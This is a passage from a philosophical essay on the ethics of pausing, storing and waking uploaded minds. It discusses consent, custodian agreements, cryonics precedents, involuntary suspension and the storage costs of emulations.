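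Anyone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it makes somebody's life go worse will reject this and say that the operator did not wrong the town. They would still condemn almost every real pause imposed on an unwilling person, because no custodian can make a file perfectly safe or keep the rest of the world from changing in the meantime.

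## Consent to being paused and to being woken

If the operator who stopped Edith's town wronged the people in it, he did so by deciding for them. He could have asked first, but consent to a long pause has unusual limits. An upload must give it before the pause and can't withdraw it until somebody restarts the program. The upload also agrees to wake in a world that nobody can describe. David, who wants to see 2526, knows about as much about that year as somebody in 1526 knew about ours.

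### Anaesthesia, advance directives and cryonics

A surgical patient also agrees beforehand and can't object once the anaesthetic takes effect. Surgeons can rely on that agreement because the operation takes hours, the risks are well known from earlier patients, and the world hardly changes in the meantime. The patient normally wakes once the anaesthetist stops giving the drug, but a paused upload wakes only if somebody acts, and David could be forgotten. Consent to surgery is a good model for a pause of a few hours while an operator replaces a machine, but a poor one for a pause of five centuries.

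In an advance directive, people set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Others then have to apply those instructions to events the writer didn't foresee, as David's custodian will. The best-known philosophical problem with directives is what to do when the person has changed since writing one. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin considered a woman with dementia who is happy, but who had earlier asked doctors not to treat her if she reached that state. He thought they should respect her earlier wish. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the woman's present interests should count for more. This problem doesn't arise for David because his mind doesn't change during the pause. His instructions never override a later David with different wishes, but they go out of date as the world changes. Relatives and doctors usually read a directive within a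 few decades, while David's instructions may have to guide people who no longer use words like "cure" or "war" as he did.

Consent is a harder question if somebody alters a mind while it is in storage. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines constitutions that AI agents drafted in 40 sessions. Rules about consent appeared in 35 of them, and some clauses required an agent's consent before anyone returned it to an earlier state, merged it with another or ended it. No clause dealt with whether consent given before such a change still binds whoever exists afterwards. Consent given before a plain pause presumably still binds, since the mind is the same.

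Cryonics contracts are the closest precedent. Under Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement*, a living member contracts with an Arizona non-profit company. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Terms and Conditions* also lets members list people or organisations who might give money, help to move them elsewhere or take over their care. Members must guarantee the funding before joining. In one undated list of fees, Alcor put $115,000 of the $200,000 minimum for a whole body into a trust for long-term care. Alcor uses the trust's investment income to pay for storage, and also aims to build up capital for revival and a return to society.

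The comparison fails in three ways. Alcor's documents deal with the remains of people whom doctors have declared legally dead, so a patient has no standing to complain, whereas a court might treat David as alive. A dying member gives up very little by agreeing, but David gives up the life he could have gone on living, so he needs better information before he signs. And Alcor can't ask its patients anything because nobody knows how to revive them, while David's custodian could wake him at any time and ask what he wants.

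### What an agreement should settle

David's agreement should begin with his purpose in being paused, because nobody can list every event in advance and his custodian would otherwise have to guess which ones justify waking him. If computing becomes very cheap in 2090, for example, that is a reason to wake him if he is waiting for an affordable life, but not if he wants to see the distant future.

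David's pause also needs a maximum length. The custodian should have no power to extend it, even if the custodian believes David would want more time, because David can ask for more himself once he is awake.

The wake conditions should include problems as well as the event David is waiting for. He might ask his custodian to wake him early if a government threatens the vault, a new law would take paused people's property, or his money is running low. Otherwise the custodian could follow the agreement exactly while David lost everything he planned to live on.

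Periodic waking comes closest to giving David a way to withdraw his consent. Without it, a decision he made in 2026 would still bind him in 2500. If the custodian wakes him for a day every ten years, he has 49 chances to change his mind before 2526. At the 2026 estimate of $80,000 an hour, those days would cost about $94 million, compared with about $420 million for 500 years of storage, and take up seven weeks of his life. Waking him for an hour each time would cost under $4 million in total, but that is little time to judge a new decade, especially if the custodian is his only source of news. He should be able to talk to outsiders. If his time runs out before he decides, it is safer to pause him for one more year than for another ten.

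If David wakes and wants to stay awake, the custodian should let him, even if he left orders not to. Some psychiatric patients sign "Ulysses" agreements, which ask doctors to overrule their objections during a future crisis. Those patients expect an illness to distort their judgment, but David has no such reason to distrust his later judgment.

The choice of custodian matters most for a person who can't complain. A custodian who earns a yearly fee gains by never waking David, and one who keeps the remaining money if David is lost gains by losing him. It would be better to make much of the payment depend on a successful waking and leave the rest of the fund to someone else. David should also choose an agent, independent of the custodian, who can inspect the files and order a waking. If each agent serves for 25 years, there will be 19 handovers by 2526. If each handover has a 1 percent chance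 of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 17 percent. David could reduce this risk by confirming the next agent himself whenever he wakes.

Storage that costs about $840,000 a year needs a fund of $42 million if the money earns 2 percent above inflation. At 1 percent, the fund runs out in about 70 years. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* describes the usual arrangement in cryonics, in which each patient's lump sum goes into a common fund and the interest pays for the whole group. Pooling the money spreads the cost of an unexpectedly expensive patient, but one bad investment can threaten everyone's care.

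The agreement therefore has to cover what happens if the money runs out. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Agreement Addendum* provides for keeping only the head and brain if a member's funding won't cover preservation of the whole body. Contracts for stored cells or tissue can be harsher. One from the Cleveland Clinic ends if the client doesn't pay, and the clinic may then thaw or discard the specimen. David's custodian could first cut costs by keeping fewer copies and then look for another custodian. It should wake him before the fund is empty so that he can choose between looking for more money, staying awake until the rest is spent and going back to storage on worse terms. An hour awake costs as much as 35 days of storage, so the agreement should set aside money for waking him.

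Finally, David should set the conditions under which he can be woken. If his only condition were a date, a custodian could meet it by starting him in 2526 as an unpaid worker with no way to contact anyone. He might require money to live on, a speed at which he can deal with other people, outside contact, no editing without permission, and the freedom to leave or pause again. About $35,000 invested now at 2 percent would pay for a year at human speed in 2526 at today's prices, provided that 500 years pass without a theft, a default or a war that wipes out the savings.

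No custodian can promise all of this. Stanford's *In Vitro Fertilization Consent Booklet* warns patients that the hospital can't guarantee what they will be able to do with their frozen embryos, because medicine and the law are changing quickly. A custodian should give David the same warning and tell him which terms it will try to keep and which it will keep even if it loses money.

### LoadBear's published terms

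DataPacRat's short fiction *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* shows what terms an upload might set for being run. LoadBear dies in 2028, and his body goes into cryonic storage. By 2040 he has been uploaded, and his copies have made his original file public. Anyone may run it if they don't charge him an unreasonable debt for starting him and either give him a realistic chance to pay it off or set him free. They also must not torture him, and must allow him uncensored contact with at least one outside body, such as the government of Canada.

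The person woken under these terms never agreed to them. The public file holds only his memories up to his death, so he learns about the terms from a prepared script. His later copies agreed for him. They know his character better than any relative could, and they have been through the same waking. But they want many copies in the world so that LoadBear never dies out, and each new copy has to work for whoever starts it.

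Under the rules, returning LoadBear to an earlier saved state counts as much the same as deleting him, and needs his consent beforehand. Owners who no longer want to run him should pause him and store the file, or give it to someone who will run him. They should also stop charging interest and asking for payments until somebody restarts him. His consent is valid only if he is competent when he gives it, so an owner can't get him drunk and hold him to what he agreed to.

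However, the terms have a gap because they let owners run LoadBear as slowly as they like, even at a millionth of human speed. That is almost a pause, but LoadBear would not get the protections he has when paused, and contact with Canada would be useless to him at that speed.

The terms are also hard to enforce. LoadBear can refuse to work for an owner who breaks them, and anyone who starts him in secret risks prosecution in some places. Still, 2,387 copies are running in the story, and another 182, about 7 percent of the known copies, have failed to report on schedule.

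### Pausing somebody who hasn't agreed

When an upload can't pay its bills, the operator has a good reason to stop running it but hardly any reason to erase it, because a year's storage costs the same as about ten and a half hours of running. A deposit equal to 6 percent of a year's running costs, invested at a 2 percent return, would pay for storage indefinitely, so a law could require operators to collect one in advance.

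A paused upload can't earn the money to pay for being run again. Alexander and Simon, discussed below, list freedom from imprisonment for debt among the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries. An operator who stops providing free computing isn't imprisoning the debtor, but one who refuses to release the file to a friend willing to run the debtor comes much closer to it. In DataPacRat's story, an owner may be an em who can no longer afford to run both itself and LoadBear. LoadBear would like the owner to store him, but he doesn't expect it to give up its own life to honor a contract.

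Pausing an upload as punishment keeps a dangerous person away from others without making them suffer in a cell. But the mind doesn't change during a pause, so the prisoner can't reflect, learn or apologise. The punishment is waking to find that their children have grown up and friends have died, and the children lose a parent for those years. A judge would have to set the sentence in objective time, because no subjective time passes during a pause and a sentence measured that way would never end.

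Pausing an upload without asking it first is easiest to justify in an emergency. If fire reaches a data centre, an operator who pauses an upload to move it can reasonably presume its consent, as a surgeon does with an unconscious accident victim. The operator can presume consent only for as long as the rescue takes.

It is harder to decide whether dangerous people may be paused without their consent. Alexander and Simon's *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers this question under American law for future AI systems that might count as persons, and mentions uploads only in passing. They argue that such persons would have a right to continue existing, which protects them from permanent deletion. Suspension that preserves their whole state would restrict only their liberty, and the law already allows that for quarantine and for the involuntary commitment of people who are a danger to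 others.

Alexander and Simon want an emergency stop to be followed quickly by a hearing before a board of humans and AI persons. Each AI person could choose an agent in advance to speak for them, and the government would keep a register of agents. The board would review each suspension at set intervals, and each time the government might have to show that no available treatment would make release safe. It might also have to pay for research into one. Without a real chance of release, they write, an endless suspension would amount to deletion. They point to an American test for deciding how much procedure is due, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest.

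Alexander and Simon understate what a suspended person can lose. They write that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, and compare its situation to dreamless sleep. That may be nearly true of a system with no family or friends, but Edith could lose almost everyone she knows. A court that applied their reasoning to uploads would have to count those losses when it weighed her interest. Alexander and Simon describe stopping people because of predicted danger as perhaps the most controversial part of their proposal.

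### A mind that can't say what it wants

An early scan may produce an upload with brain damage. Sandberg asks in io9 when we should "pull the plug" on such an emulation, or whether we would "store it indefinitely". In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says there would be a duty to look after flawed emulations. He thinks researchers might not be allowed to switch them off, and he is unsure whether they could store them and try to make a better version. In a 2014 paper quoted by BioEdge, he warns that the same rule could leave society with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources.

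Suppose Edith's emulation develops a fault that leaves her in constant distress and unable to speak. If her custodian has to keep her state on the chips while she runs, the options are roughly these.

| Option | Distress in one year | What remains possible | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at human speed | A full year | Treating her and trying to ask her | $700 million |
| Run at s = 1/1,000 | About 8¾ hours | The same, very slowly | $700 million |
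| Pause | None | Restarting her if somebody finds a treatment | $840,000 |
| Erase | None | Nothing | Almost nothing |

If an upload is in distress and can't be asked for consent, pausing her until she can be asked seems much better than leaving her running, provided that doctors can work on a treatment while she is paused. They could study the stored file or test repairs on small parts of it. Running a full copy of her to test a treatment would create a second person in distress.

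Erasing Edith could still be better than pausing her if waking her is likely enough to go badly. Suppose that waking her would turn out well with probability p and badly with probability q, and that the bad life would be as bad for her as the good one would be good. Pausing is then better only if p is greater than q. Someone who expects the custodian's successors to be cruel might reasonably prefer erasure. But Edith should make this decision herself, in advance, because a custodian would save the cost of storage by erasing her.

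If she were confused but content, pausing her would be the wrong choice, because it would take away a life she was enjoying for the sake of an answer she might never be able to give. In DataPacRat's story, the 23 damaged copies of LoadBear that the others recover live at low speed in safe places while researchers look for a cure. This keeps them in some contact with the world, but it is a good choice only if they aren't suffering.

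An upload's earlier saved states can also be consulted about its wishes, which is impossible for a hospital patient. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could review later changes to it and approve or veto them after seeing their effects. A custodian could wake a healthy copy of Edith from before the fault, show her the records and ask what to do. She would be the best available source on Edith's wishes. But she would also be a second person who needs money to live on, so if the damaged Edith owns the savings, the copy has a financial interest in the answer. If the fault dates from the scan, no healthy saved state exists, and the only guide is whatever the biological person wrote beforehand.

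### When the original agrees for the copy

An upload could copy itself and agree that the copy will stay paused as a reserve. Unlike LoadBear, the copy would remember agreeing, but that isn't enough, because the original may have agreed while expecting to be the one who goes on living, as Paul Durham did in Egan's novel. A simple precaution is to run the copy for ten minutes, which costs about $13,000, and ask again once it knows it is the copy. If it refuses, the original has to share resources with it. Ideally, the original should plan for a refusal before making the copy.

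Even consent from every copy may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds if somebody has engineered them to give it, or if one unusually compliant person makes a huge number of copies to meet demand. A company could choose a worker who never minds a pause, copy them a million times and switch the copies off between jobs for decades. Every copy would have agreed, but a regulator would still have reason to limit how long the company could leave them paused.

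Most saved files aren't meant to wake. An upload that saves itself every five minutes makes more than 100,000 backups in a year, and treating each as a paused person whom nobody may erase would make backups unaffordable. Sandberg tells Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which somebody loses only the memories made since the last backup. On this view, erasing an old backup while its owner goes on living does very little harm. But if the owner dies, the last backup may be the only way for that person to continue.

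### The right not to be shut down

The first right on Dvorsky's list in io9 is not to be shut down against one's will. David can still choose to pause, so this right avoids Hanson's objection that rights remove options. But taken literally, it covers both a tenth-of-a-second stop for maintenance and permanent erasure, which need different rules. It also leaves open who would pay to keep a bankrupt upload running, at $700 million a year on the 2026 estimate.

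Alexander and Simon distinguish between existence and liberty, which allows a cheaper rule. An upload could have a nearly absolute right not to be deleted and a weaker right to keep running, which would give way to emergencies, public danger or a lack of money. They cite Anthropic's promise to preserve its released AI models as evidence that storage can be affordable, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending about 0.1 percent of an AI system's budget on it. That share of an upload's running costs would pay for only about 50 minutes of storage for every hour awake, so a person who might sleep for centuries would need a larger deposit.

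Uploads may also have obligations to others when they pause. *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses the characters who might live in an upload's virtual world, some of whom might be able to suffer. It proposes that an upload must notice signs of suffering in these characters and stop whatever is causing it. It would also forbid deleting them against their will, except in self-defence. The policy doesn't cover pausing, but if David's virtual house contains such characters and he pauses it along with himself, he pauses them without their consent. He should either ask them first or pay to keep the house running.

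### Whether waking needs consent

A custodian can't ask David whether he wants to wake without waking him. Consent to waking therefore has to come from an earlier decision, or somebody has to presume it.

If David left no instructions, waking him briefly is usually safer than leaving him paused. He can pause again if he doesn't like what he finds, but a mistaken decision to leave him paused may last until his file is lost. This argument assumes that he is free to pause again. It fails if waking him would restart severe pain, or if whoever wakes him wants to question him, sell his work or stop him from leaving.

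Some people might never want to be woken under certain conditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a digital person is easy to restore from a saved copy, and suggests considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently, including a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. The ban would have to apply to each new custodian of the file, and it is unclear how long an objection should last. If Edith refuses to wake under a dictatorship, it seems reasonable to wake her after the dictatorship falls. If she refuses to wake under any conditions, the custodian's only reason to keep her file is the hope that she was wrong.

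Consent must also cover the form in which a person wakes. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey that asked people who work on preserving the dying whether emulating a preserved brain would count as genuine revival, and they disagreed. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would share that enthusiasm simply because it was faithful. So if David's custodian restarts him on new hardware with a modified program and he says he is happy with the result, this is weak evidence that he survived, and no evidence if the modification made him easier to please.

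The agent David chose is the obvious person to refuse a waking on his behalf. His family could take over if he chose nobody, and a court if he has no family left. The custodian shouldn't have this power, because it may be earning a fee for keeping him paused. An agent might refuse because a war has broken out, because the offered conditions fall short of the agreement, or because the treatment he was waiting for doesn't work yet. Each refusal should expire after a fixed time, perhaps a year, and the agent should have to give reasons to somebody independent before making another. Otherwise an agent could refuse every year until the money ran out, and David would die without anyone having decided to erase him.
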